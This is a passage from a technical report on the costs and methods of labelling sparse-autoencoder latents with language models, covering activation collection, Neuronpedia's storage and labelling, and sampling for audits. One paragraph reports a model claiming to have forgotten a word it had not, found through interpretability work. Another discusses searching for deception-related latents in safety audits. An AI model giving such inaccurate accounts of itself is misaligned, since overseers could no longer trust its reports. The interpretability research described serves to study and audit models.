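Memory can be a tighter limit than computing time. In an example from Delphi's documentation, the software processes eight passages of 256 tokens at a time. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the encoder's output for one layer takes about 1.1 GB before the software removes the zeros, and 42 layers at once would take 45 GB. The software can process the layers one at a time to avoid this. CLT-Forge divides the latents among several workers, each holding only part of the encoder.

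A project can also run extra text for the rare latents alone. Gemma Scope's dictionaries use the JumpReLU activation function, which gives each latent its own threshold, so the software can calculate one latent without the others. Running another 100 million tokens for the rarest 30% of latents on all layers of Gemma 2 9B would take an estimated four and a half hours on an A100 at the faster rate and cost about $8. This doesn't work for TopK dictionaries, which keep only the K largest values on each token, because the software has to calculate every latent to find those values.

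### Transluce's 10 billion tokens

Transluce's price of $0.046 per neuron does not include the cost of collecting excerpts from its one million chats and 10 billion tokens of web text. Choi and colleagues cut the web text into excerpts of 65 tokens and put the same 30-token chat opening before each.

If they processed the whole sample, the repeated opening brought the total, including the chats, to about 14.7 billion tokens. The subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, would need about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations to process them. At the speed of the Llama 3 8B neuron project, this would take an estimated 345 hours on one A100 and cost about $620 at Transluce's 2024 rate, adding 3% to its bill of $21,125. About a third of the computation would be spent on the repeated opening, and prefix caching could avoid this repetition.

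Transluce reports a much lower figure of 64 hours on two A100s, or about $230. But processing 14.7 billion tokens in that time would require more operations per second than an A100 can perform at the usual 16-bit precision, even if the software processed the opening only once. Transluce drew the excerpts at random from the documents, so it may have used only part of the web sample. At the speed assumed above, 128 GPU-hours would cover about 5.5 billion tokens. Either way, collection added only 1% to 3% to the cost, though Transluce used hundreds of times as much text as EleutherAI.

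### Goodfire's harvest from a trillion-parameter model

Collection is harder when the subject model does not fit on one GPU. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the company collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model with a trillion parameters. A developer quoted by the blogger Simon Willison says the parameters take four bits each, which adds up to roughly 500 GB. Goodfire split the model across eight GPUs.

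Goodfire used SGLang, a program for serving models to many users at high speed, and added code to copy out the activations. SGLang batches unrelated texts together and cuts long texts into pieces, so Goodfire's code had to record which token each vector came from. Moving the vectors off the GPUs could have slowed the model down, so the code first copied them to a reserved area of GPU memory. Separate processes then moved them to main memory and then to disk while the model continued with the next batch.

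One group of eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten groups collected activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours, and the compressed vectors for a single layer took up about 33 TB. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken almost a week on the same hardware. The run used about 480 GPU-hours. Goodfire doesn't name the type of GPU, but at the H100 rental price of $2.82 an hour quoted earlier, the run would have cost about $1,350.

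Goodfire collected these activations to train a dictionary, so it had to save the full vectors. A labelling run could use the finished dictionary and save only the active latents. The table gives the estimated cost of such a run, assuming the same speed and rental price, 50 active latents per token, and 12 bytes per activation.

| Tokens | Time on eight GPUs | GPU-hours | Cost | Saved activations |
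|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 12 minutes | 1.6 | $4.50 | 6 GB |
| 100 million | 2 hours | 16 | $45 | 60 GB |
| 1 billion | 20 hours | 160 | $450 | 600 GB |
| 10 billion | 8 days | 1,600 | $4,500 | 6 TB |

The estimates leave out the time to load the model, which could be longer than the 12-minute run. They also leave out the encoder. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters on each token, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token. An encoder with a million latents would add about 15 billion, but it would reduce the data moved off the GPUs from about 14,000 bytes per token, for a full vector, to about 600.

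Collecting activations over 10 million tokens costs little, even for a trillion-parameter model. Writing and scoring labels for a million latents with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $1,790, with 100 scored excerpts per latent. Collection would cost that much only at around 4 billion tokens, which would be enough text to find 140 examples of a latent that is active about once in 29 million tokens.

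These figures assume that the text already exists. Goodfire's speed applies to reading text, when the model can process many tokens at once. Generating text is much slower because the model has to produce each token before it can start on the next. Labelling the latents behind Kimi's reasoning would require examples of that reasoning, which would have to be generated first if nobody had saved any. Collecting activations from them would then cost the same as from any other text.

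## Neuronpedia: storing, serving and labelling tens of millions of latents

Many research groups publish their activations and labels on Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data OpenAI had released. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (March 2025), Lin reported that the site held more than 60 million latents from 11 models, over 50 million labels and over 3 billion activations.

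### What the site keeps for each latent

Neuronpedia's page for latent 11379 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 27B shows the latent's label, "costs and fees", and the name of the explainer that wrote it. Below the label, the page lists the ten tokens that the latent promotes most, including "costs", "expenses" and "outlay", and the ten it suppresses most. The latent is active on 0.035% of tokens, which the site calls its activation density. Neuronpedia also shows the excerpts on which a latent is most active and, for some models, lets visitors test it on their own text.

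The promoted tokens take almost no compute to find. A model turns its final activation vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token by multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix. Software can multiply the latent's direction by the same matrix to see which scores it raises, without needing any text.

The excerpts and the density have to be computed from text. For the Gemma 2 27B dictionary, Neuronpedia used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or 3.1 million tokens, and the "costs and fees" latent was active on about 1,100 of those tokens. A latent has to be active at least once in 63,000 tokens to produce 50 activations from that much text. For a newer dictionary on Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens, or 122 million tokens, which is enough to find 50 activations of a latent that is active once in 2.4 million tokens. At the faster collection speed estimated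 earlier, this run would take about ten hours on an A100 and cost about $18 at 2024 rental prices.

Building the pages takes longer than running the model. The documentation of the site's code, Neuronpedia (2023), gives a time of 30 minutes to a few hours per dictionary, using the example of a dictionary of about 32,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The model could process 3.1 million tokens in under two minutes on an A100. Most of the remaining time presumably goes into computing the latents, which the software handles 128 at a time, and picking out their excerpts. At $1.79 an hour, 30 minutes to three hours of processor time per dictionary works out to $27 to $164 per million latents, which is in the same range as the cost of writing the labels with a small model.

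Visitors can search the labels by meaning, so a search for "cat" also finds "feline" and "tabby". An OpenAI embedding model turns the search term into a vector of 256 numbers, and the database compares it with the labels' vectors. At four bytes per number, the vectors for 50 million labels take up about 51 GB.

### Where 67 kilobytes per latent go

Lin put the size of the public datasets at over 4 TB. For 60 million latents with about 50 activations each, that is about 67 KB per latent, or 1,300 bytes per activation.

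Nearly all of this is probably text. A 128-token excerpt takes an estimated 1,300 bytes if the file stores every token as text with its activation. Labels and search vectors add little. The project on Llama 3 8B neurons described earlier stored only each excerpt's position, in about eight bytes, which would reduce 50 activations to 400 bytes per latent. But the server would then have to look up the text each time someone opened a page.

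In November 2026 the home page still listed the total as "five+ terabytes", which looks too low. The site had by then added the dictionaries of Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's second public collection, which have more than 64 million latents across ten models (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*). At 67 KB each, those latents alone would take 4.3 TB. Either the figure is out of date or the newer pages store less per latent.

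### Disk space, a database and a loaded model

Neuronpedia runs on a web application, a Postgres database, inference servers for the subject models, and a labelling server that uses EleutherAI's Delphi. The inference servers cost the most because each model needs its own.

The table estimates the monthly cost of these resources and does not show Neuronpedia's actual bills. The storage prices are Amazon's approximate US list prices in 2025, since Neuronpedia keeps its public datasets on Amazon S3. The GPU price is the $2.82 an hour quoted earlier for an H100.

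| Resource | Price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 TB of bulk storage | 2.3 cents per GB | $115 |
| 5 TB of disk for a managed Postgres database | 11.5 cents per GB | $575 |
| One H100, enough for a 27-billion-parameter model | $2.82 an hour | $2,060 |
| Two H100s, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model | $5.64 an hour | $4,120 |

A database costs more than bulk storage because it needs faster disks to find one record among billions in a fraction of a second. It also needs a server with plenty of memory, which could add several hundred dollars a month.

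Storage is still cheap per latent. A million latents at 67 KB each take 67 GB, which costs $1.50 a month in bulk storage or $7.70 on database disks. Five years on database disks would cost about $460, or about a quarter of the $1,790 it costs to write a million labels and score each on 100 excerpts with Claude Haiku 5.5.

The cost of a loaded model depends on how many hours it stays loaded, not on how many latents visitors test. An H100 costs $2,060 a month. The home page listed just over 40 models in November 2026, and an H100 for each would cost more than $80,000 a month, though many of the models are small enough for cheaper cards.

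Neuronpedia therefore limits live testing. Visitors can browse EleutherAI's dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, but they have to contact the team to run text through it, according to Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*. When the site added Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, it allowed up to four prompts of 256 tokens per request, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Neuronpedia gives researchers higher limits for free if they ask.

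Reading stored data takes much less processing, but heavy users can still overload the database. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reported a record of 100,000 requests a day to the site's API. One researcher who fetched a dictionary of 131,072 latents one by one would exceed that. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) asks users to download the bulk files instead. Since the code is public, a research group can also load those files into its own copy of the site, on servers it pays for.

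### The 2024 funding request

The only detailed budget dates from early 2024, when Neuronpedia asked for $250,000 on the funding site Manifund to cover one year.

| Item | Amount requested | Share of $250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and databases | $3,000 to $5,000 a month | 14% to 24% |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month | 14% |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000 to $7,000 a month | 24% to 34% |
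| Taxes | $90,000 a year | 36% |

Most of the money was to pay people, and labelling isn't listed as a separate item. Lin was doing all the programming and reported working more than 70 hours a week.

Lin has since marked the request as outdated, and the server figure is a poor estimate of current costs. At the time, the site held about 295,000 dictionary latents for GPT-2 Small, a model that can run without a GPU. Lin wanted to add GPT-2 XL but warned that the necessary GPU "gets expensive super fast". The site now serves a model about 47 times as large as GPT-2 XL. Renting the two H100s for that model at current prices would use up most of the old server budget.

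*Decode*, Neuronpedia's donation page for the organisation that now runs the site, has no newer budget. The site's supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and Anthropic, so the actual cost may be spread across grants and donated computing for which there is no public total.

### Labels from small models

Neuronpedia first tried to get labels from people by turning the task into a game with leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted over 10,000 labels for neurons, and half of those labels scored higher than GPT-4's. But 10,000 is tiny next to 60 million latents, and Lin dropped the game in early 2024.

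The site then used small commercial models to write automatic labels. The 2024 launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, described the labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo as "not currently amazing". For later dictionaries, Neuronpedia used GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's original prompt. If the prompts were as long as those Lee and colleagues measured, a million labels cost about $370 at 2024 prices.

In June 2025 Lin introduced a method called np_max-act-logits, which gives the explainer less text and more clues. The software cuts each excerpt to 24 tokens around the strongest activation, then adds three lists:

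- the tokens on which the latent is most active
- the tokens that come immediately after them
- the ten tokens that the latent promotes most.

The explainer looks for a pattern in the lists and describes it in as few words as possible. The prompt forbids padding such as "tokens related to".

The second list is for latents that anticipate the next token. One latent in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is active just before the number 8. With the older method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled it "citation numbers", because the numbers in the prompt drew attention to the tokens where the latent was active rather than the ones that followed. In the new prompt, every entry in the second list was "8", and the label became "say 8". The promoted tokens would not have helped, since they were unrelated to the number.

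The older method had described another latent as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new label was "cities", because the tokens the latent promotes are all cities. A third latent's 23-word description was replaced with "sounds".

All the information in the lists was already in the database, so the improvement required no further runs of the subject model. But Lin chose the three examples and gave no scores for a random sample. Lin also acknowledges that the method may miss subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it favours very short answers and often relies on lists of tokens without their context, though Lin had not found a case of this at the time. Still, an explainer given 24 tokens cannot recognise a pattern that takes 100 tokens to develop.

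The choice of explainer model still affects the label. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* page of recent results includes two labels for the same latent in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, at most one of which can be a good description. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it "con", after an excerpt containing "non-consecutively", while GPT-4.1 nano labelled it "science/tech".

Lin ran the new method on layers 16 to 25 of one set of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. These are the last ten of the model's 26 layers and hold about 164,000 of the set's 426,000 latents. Lin may have left out the rest because latents near the end of a model tend to affect the next token directly, and two of the three lists are designed to reveal such effects. Cost is unlikely to have been the reason, since GPT-4o mini could have labelled the other 262,000 latents for about $80, even with prompts of 2,000 tokens.

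### Fewer instructions, and no scores

A later method keeps the 24-token excerpts and the lists but drops most of the instructions and examples, relying on newer models to find the pattern, according to Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*. Its published output shows ten entries in each list, so the excerpts come to about 240 tokens. With the lists and short instructions, the prompt might take 750 tokens, and a label takes about ten. At Claude Haiku 5.5 prices, labelling a million latents this way would cost about $80.

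Neuronpedia has used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, for many of these labels. Some are useful, such as "browser developer tools" and "polishing writing", but a latent whose excerpt is about non-monogamy was labelled "M". In another case the model wrote thousands of characters of analysis instead of a label and stopped after "Let's reconsider", and the software published all of it as the label. Such failures barely affect the bill, because an answer of 1,500 tokens costs only about as much as nine ordinary labels, but they leave the latent without a usable label. A simple length limit would catch them.

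General instructions also work badly on unusual subject models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that when Neuronpedia added an OpenAI model trained only on Python, its existing methods produced labels like "snippets of code". The team had to remove unfamiliar words from the sample code and write a new prompt, which led to labels like "for loop and its iterable". This work takes staff time even when the model calls are almost free.

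Skipping scoring saves the most money. Some Gemma Scope 2 pages have a label from Flash-Lite and the note "No Scores". At Claude Haiku 5.5 prices, labelling 64 million latents this way would cost about $5,100, and detection scoring on 100 excerpts per latent would add about $108,000. Readers have to judge unscored labels from the excerpts next to them.

### Writing labels when somebody asks

Some latents have no label until a visitor generates one. Neuronpedia's page for one GPT-2 Small latent shows the note "No Explanations Found" and a button that generates a label with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Visitors can also use the button to add a second label to a latent that already has one.

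This makes sense if visitors look at only a small share of the latents. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Claude Haiku 5.5, so labelling a whole dictionary with Haiku costs about as much as labelling one latent in 80 with Fable. But a search by meaning can only find latents that have labels. To find the others, a visitor has to run text through the subject model, which must be loaded, and see which latents are active.

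A compromise is to relabel only the most-used dictionaries. In November 2025 Neuronpedia used the newer method on selected layers of Gemma Scope dictionaries for four models. If it covered every latent in those dictionaries, it relabelled about 2 million of the more than 30 million in the collection. At $80 per million, the model calls would have cost about $160.

Neuronpedia has also started to collect labels that other researchers have already paid for. In November 2026 it added 8.6 million neurons and 1.3 million "community explanations", according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. These labels cover at most about 15% of the neurons.

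### interp-engine and the cost of serving

In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, the software that now runs its models. Interpretability tools have often been slow because they use libraries made for experiments, which let researchers read and change activations but handle few requests at a time. The new engine builds on vLLM, a program for serving language models to many users at once, and adds access to 34 places inside a model.

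Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, compares the engine with Transformers, the standard library for running open-weight models. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the engine's throughput was more than 40 times that of Transformers. In a separate demonstration on the same model, the engine generated a text about seven times as fast, with the same outputs. Throughput usually counts the tokens from all simultaneous requests, so it can rise much more than the speed of a single answer.

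The improvement over Neuronpedia's own earlier servers may be different. Chanin and colleagues reported in January that, before interp-engine, several of its larger models ran on nnsight, another research library. *vLLM-Lens*, which describes a separate tool built on vLLM, suggests that the speedup depends heavily on which library is being replaced. That tool extracted activations from one layer of a 30-billion-parameter model 8.1 times as fast as Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as the version of nnsight available at the time, and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, a popular research library. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without any extraction, so reading activations need not slow a model down much.

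Higher throughput lowers the cost of a request only if there are enough requests to keep the processor busy. The record of 100,000 requests a day averages 1.2 per second across all models, and many of those requests only read the database. Most of the GPUs would probably sit idle for much of such a day, and a faster engine would not make them cheaper to rent. This fits Lin's plan to use the extra capacity to raise the site's request limits, accept longer texts and host larger models.

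A collection run benefits more directly because it keeps the processor busy throughout. At the speeds measured for vLLM-Lens, a job that takes eight hours with Transformers would take about one hour, and the rental cost would fall in proportion.

The engine can also reduce the fixed cost by helping users avoid renting more hardware than they need. Its GPU sizer takes a model and the places in it that a researcher wants to read, then finds the smallest single-GPU setup with enough memory. The fastest mode uses more memory, so a site with few visitors may do better with a slower mode on a cheaper GPU.

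## Labelling a sample instead of the whole dictionary

Neuronpedia keeps its costs down by labelling with small models and skipping most of the scoring. In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents and Anthropic trained one with 34 million, but both based their published scores on a few hundred latents at a time. A random sample of this size is enough to measure a dictionary's average quality, but it will almost certainly miss any particular latent a researcher wants to find.

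### What Anthropic and OpenAI scored

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. In the largest, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million to label.

The team picked 100 latents and 100 neurons at random to test whether the latents were easier to interpret. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than the one being studied, wrote a label for each and predicted its activations on new text from the label, much as in OpenAI's simulation. The latents scored significantly higher on average.

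The team also labelled latents to find out which concepts the dictionaries cover. It ran a prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" through the model and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled them, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept. Testing 200 concepts in each of four categories this way takes 4,000 labels, or 0.03% of the 12 million latents.

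Templeton and colleagues say their dictionaries hold too many latents to inspect them all. Labelling 12 million latents and scoring each by detection on 100 excerpts would have cost about $650,000 at EleutherAI's July 2024 prices for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a reader's comment on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, Anthropic's online catalogue shows 1,000 random latents from each dictionary, which gives a fairer impression than hand-picked examples.

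OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, had only 7% dead latents. According to *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, the researchers checked latents by looking at documents that activate them. They computed simulation scores on dictionaries for the much smaller GPT-2 Small, using 400 random latents from each, and found it hard to see trends in the results. They also report that many latents, especially in GPT-4, are active on text with no single common meaning, so labelling all 16 million would have produced many poor labels.

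### Token patterns instead of labels

Huang and colleagues found that simulation can give a high score to a label that is too broad. In OpenAI's example, a latent is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covers every "stop" still scores well. The label has high recall because it covers a large share of the latent's activations, but low precision because the latent is active on only a small share of the tokens the label covers.

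Measuring precision requires running the simulator on a lot of text where the latent is inactive, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* calls "extremely expensive" with GPT-4. The problem is worse for larger dictionaries, because their latents activate less often and are more specific.

OpenAI therefore used an improved version of Neuron to Graph, a method that describes a latent with short token patterns and needs no explainer. It works as follows:

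1. The software takes up to 16 random excerpts on which the latent is active.
2. For each excerpt, it finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half the original strength or more.
3. It replaces each token in that ending with a meaningless padding token. If the latent stays active, that position becomes a wildcard, which matches any token.
4. It adds a padding token at the beginning to check whether the latent depends on the position in the text.
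5. It merges the resulting patterns into a tree that other software can match against new text.

For the example above, the patterns might be "don't stop" and "can't stop". OpenAI used another 16 activations to measure recall. Measuring precision also takes very little computation, because it only involves matching patterns against text.

Building the patterns does require the subject model, and longer patterns cost more. If the software tries the shortest endings first, the model processes about 20 tokens per excerpt for a three-token pattern, or 300 per latent. For a pattern that needs a full 64-token excerpt, it processes about 100,000 tokens per latent. With an 8-billion-parameter model at the A100 speed and price used earlier, a million latents would cost $13 at the shorter length and $4,200 at the longer.

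It also works best on them. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so they were nearly always right but missed almost half of the activations. For another latent, which responds to digits in dates and serial numbers, they had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. OpenAI acknowledges that the method captures only very simple patterns. The published results are for GPT-2 Small.

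### How many latents a comparison needs

The uncertainty of an average score depends on the number of latents in the sample, and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary. If the scores of individual latents have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average over n random latents is

s / √n

The next table assumes s = 0.15. The last column is for comparing two dictionaries with n latents sampled from each, where the standard error of the difference is s × √(2/n).

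| Latents sampled | 95% margin for one average | 95% margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.029 | ±0.042 |
| 400 | ±0.015 | ±0.021 |
| 1,000 | ±0.009 | ±0.013 |
| 10,000 | ±0.003 | ±0.004 |

A sample of 100 is enough to detect a large difference, such as the one Anthropic found between latents and neurons. Comparing two similar dictionaries requires about 1,000 latents from each.

Benchmarks also typically label 1,000 latents. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests for dictionaries and applies it to more than 200 of them. For the labelling test, the software collects activations on 2 million tokens and picks 1,000 latents that are not dead. GPT-4o mini labels each latent and then judges 14 excerpts: ten random ones, two with the highest activations and two sampled with a weighting towards high activations. The test takes about nine minutes for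 a dictionary of 16,000 latents. An audit of the benchmark, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), describes the same approach of labelling a random selection.

The score is plain accuracy, not the balanced accuracy that EleutherAI used. A judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 0.71, so a score of 0.8 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

Like the five excerpts in EleutherAI's 2024 estimate, 14 are too few to judge an individual label, but they are a sensible number for comparing averages. The score of each latent varies for two reasons: labels differ in quality, and a small set of excerpts measures that quality imprecisely. With m excerpts per latent, the standard error of the average is

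√( (b² + p(1 − p)/m) / n )

where b is the standard deviation of the labels' true accuracies and p is their typical accuracy. Assume b = 0.1 and p = 0.75. Spreading 14,000 excerpts over 1,000 latents gives a standard error of 0.005. Using the same number on 140 latents, with 100 excerpts each, gives 0.009.

More latents also mean more labels to write, so there is a best compromise:

m = √( (cost of one label / cost of scoring one excerpt) × p(1 − p)/b² )

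At EleutherAI's token counts and Claude Haiku 5.5 prices, a label costs as much as scoring 6.6 excerpts, so the best m is about 11. Labelling 1,000 latents and scoring each on 14 excerpts would cost about 35 cents. Labelling the 15 million live latents in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary and scoring each on 100 excerpts would cost about $27,000 and add very little to a comparison of averages.

Even a sample of 1,000 latents may give more precision than the rest of the method can support. In the tests by van der Ben and colleagues described earlier, changing the body of text shifted average detection scores by up to 0.033, more than twice the margin for a difference in the table. A larger sample of latents cannot correct for that. Karvonen and colleagues also note that automated labelling scores have often not differed significantly between types of dictionary.

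Even a precisely estimated high average does not prove that a dictionary has found anything the subject model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on versions of the Pythia models whose parameters were random, so the models had learned nothing. The usual scores often did not distinguish these dictionaries from those for trained models.

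### Finding ten latents among ten million

Suppose that a dictionary has 10 million latents and ten of them concern deception. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including even one. If K of the N latents are relevant, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^K

For a 95% chance, n has to be

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K))

With K = 10, this is 10 million × (1 − 0.741), or about 2.6 million latents.

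| Relevant latents among 10 million | Sample for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 million |
| 10 | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 295,000 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 |

To have a 95% chance of including all ten, the sample would have to cover 99.5% of the dictionary.

These numbers hold only if a researcher recognises a relevant latent from its label. If only three quarters of the labels are good enough for that, the sample has to grow from 2.6 million latents to about 3.5 million. At that size, it makes more sense to label the whole dictionary. On Claude Haiku 5.5, labels without scores cost about $390 for 3.5 million latents and $1,100 for all 10 million.

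### Choosing latents with prompts and circuits

A researcher with a specific question can label only the latents relevant to it instead of a random sample. In Anthropic's dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents are active on an average token, so a 100-token prompt activates at most about 30,000, or 0.25% of the 12 million live ones. Labelling all of them with Claude Haiku 5.5 and scoring each on 100 excerpts would cost no more than about $54, even if the dictionary held a billion latents.

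Many of these latents respond to punctuation or particular words. Templeton and colleagues often used several prompts about the same concept, kept the latents active on all of them, and removed those also active on unrelated prompts. The removal step mattered even more for images, because some latents were active on almost any picture. To find latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, the team removed those also active on a photo of Taylor Swift.

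Another way to narrow the list is attribution, which estimates how much each latent contributes to a particular answer:

attribution of latent i = aᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here aᵢ is the latent's activation and dᵢ its direction. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activation vector would affect the difference between the logits of two possible answers. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the values for every latent. The exact method, ablation, sets each active latent to zero in turn and reruns the model each time. In Anthropic's examples, the two methods' results had a correlation of 0.8.

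The team tried ranking latents by activation and by attribution on a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The model has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California and Sacramento. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on this prompt, and the California latent the 97th. The ten latents with the largest effect under ablation included three of the ten most active and eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Labelling the top ten by attribution would therefore have revealed more of the reasoning than labelling the top ten by activation. The team calls the example "somewhat cherry-picked", and on some other prompts the latents with the highest attribution mainly related to the wording of the input or the output.

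OpenAI used a similar method on a GPT-2 dictionary of 131,072 latents and quickly found a latent for profanity. Turning that latent down made the model swear much less.

A researcher who labels only a few latents can afford a much better explainer. Labelling ten latents with Claude Fable 5.2 and scoring each on 100 excerpts costs about $1.40.

A researcher who has texts already sorted into two groups can label only the latents that best separate them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes using this approach on a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. For each dataset, the team tried 128 promising latents as classifiers, one at a time, and had GPT-4o label only the best. For a dataset about whether historical figures are male, the best latent responded to references to women. But some of the labels were wrong, and some of the latents had no apparent connection to the subject of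 their dataset. A latent that separates two groups of texts may be responding to an accidental difference between them, so labels for latents chosen this way need careful scoring.

OpenAI fitted a classifier to every latent for each of 61 tasks, which it says takes little compute. This method searches the whole dictionary without labelling any latents, but only for concepts that someone has already collected examples of.

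Another option is to label a circuit, the group of latents that together produce a certain behaviour. EleutherAI labelled and scored every latent in a published circuit that a model uses to classify biographies. Near the end of the circuit, some latents were active on unrelated function words and punctuation. The explainer could not find a pattern in the excerpts for one of them until it was shown that the latent promotes "her", "she" and "herself". Like the latents for which intervention scoring was designed, this one would probably score badly on detection. A project that discarded every latent with a low detection score would therefore lose some of those that matter most in the circuit.

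### Setting simple latents aside

Software can also recognise some latents well enough that they need no explainer. Dead latents are the easiest to exclude. Skipping them in Anthropic's largest dictionary would save about $39,000 at Claude Haiku 5.5 prices, with 100 scored excerpts per latent, although different text might activate some of them.

EleutherAI tested two further filters on GPT-2. The first finds positional latents, which respond to a token's position in the text rather than its content. It counts how often each latent is active at each position, then calculates the mutual information between position and activation, which measures how much knowing the position helps predict whether the latent is active. Positional latents were more common in early layers but made up less than 0.1% of the latents in every layer. Removing them would save less than $2 per million latents.

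The second filter looks for latents that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. It first selects latents with 20 or fewer different tokens among the top 80% of their activations. This step alone would also select the "don't stop" latent, which is active on a single token but depends on the word before it. The software therefore places each activating token among 19 random ones, twice, and counts how often the latent is still active. A strict version of the filter requires the latent to be active in more than 90% of these tests.

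In a sample of 1,000 latents from every second layer, EleutherAI found that a "substantial portion" of those in early layers were independent of context. A similar rule found only a few latents that are active after particular tokens.

The test with scrambled sentences takes up to about 40 sentences of 20 tokens, or 800 tokens per latent. At the collection speed used earlier for an 8-billion-parameter model, testing a million latents would cost about $33, compared with $1,790 for labelling and scoring them. The test therefore pays for itself if at least 2% of the latents tested are independent of context. The list of tokens for each of these latents is a good description and can serve as its label.

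OpenAI's data suggest how many latents depend on a limited vocabulary. For each latent, the team calculated an effective number of tokens,

exp( −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ )

where pᵥ is the share of the latent's squared activation, averaged for each token in the vocabulary, that falls on token v. A latent that responds equally to three tokens has a value of 3. About a quarter of the latents formed a distinct group, and all of these had values below 100. That is a much looser limit than EleutherAI's 20 tokens, and many of these latents may still depend on context, so a filter would probably remove fewer than a quarter.

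### The case for labelling everything

Paulo and colleagues designed their pipeline to cover millions of latents. The most practical reason to label so many is that search by meaning only finds latents that have labels. Templeton and colleagues also found that labels made all their other search methods much more effective, because a researcher could see at a glance what each latent on a list was about.

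Another reason to label the whole dictionary is to find latents that no one would think to look for, but complete labels are necessary only when no one has a prompt that would lead to the discovery. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it replied that it had. Among the latents active just before its answer, they noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they turned it up, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget. The team says it might not have predicted that this latent was involved, but it found the latent by looking at what was active on one prompt, so a label written on request would have worked as well.

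Safety audits seem to offer the strongest argument for labelling the whole dictionary, since an auditor may want to show that a model has no latent for some dangerous concept. A sample is nearly useless for this, because even if none of 1,000 random latents is relevant, as many as 0.3% of all latents could still be, or 36,000 in a dictionary of 12 million.

An audit can find concepts in the labels, but even labelling every latent would not let it rule out the others, because the dictionary itself is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Labelling that many with Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $111,000, or $1.8 million with 100 scored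 excerpts per latent.

Labelling latents on demand, as Neuronpedia's button does, saves money on those that nobody looks at. This saving is reduced because the site still has to collect and store excerpts for every latent in advance or run new text for each request. With a cheap explainer there is also little to save, since labelling 12 million latents with Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about $1,300. Scoring each one on 100 excerpts brings the total to about $21,000, so the case for covering the whole dictionary is much stronger for labels than for scores.

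A project can also label every latent with a cheap model, then do more expensive work on selected ones. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested describing latents with a cheap method, looking for disagreements with EleutherAI's own pipeline, and sending only the disputed latents to an agent that runs experiments. At the prices Parkhamchuk and Payne reported for their agent, investigating 1,000 disputed latents would cost between $390 and $1,700.

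## Naming latents without showing excerpts to a large model

A label from Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about a hundredth of a cent, so skipping the explainer call saves little. Some methods still do without the excerpts, the explainer or the label itself. Several date from when explainers were much more expensive, and most leave the cost of scoring unchanged. The better reason to use them today is that they can describe latents for which nobody has found activating text, or effects that the activating text does not reveal.

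### Labels from promoted tokens

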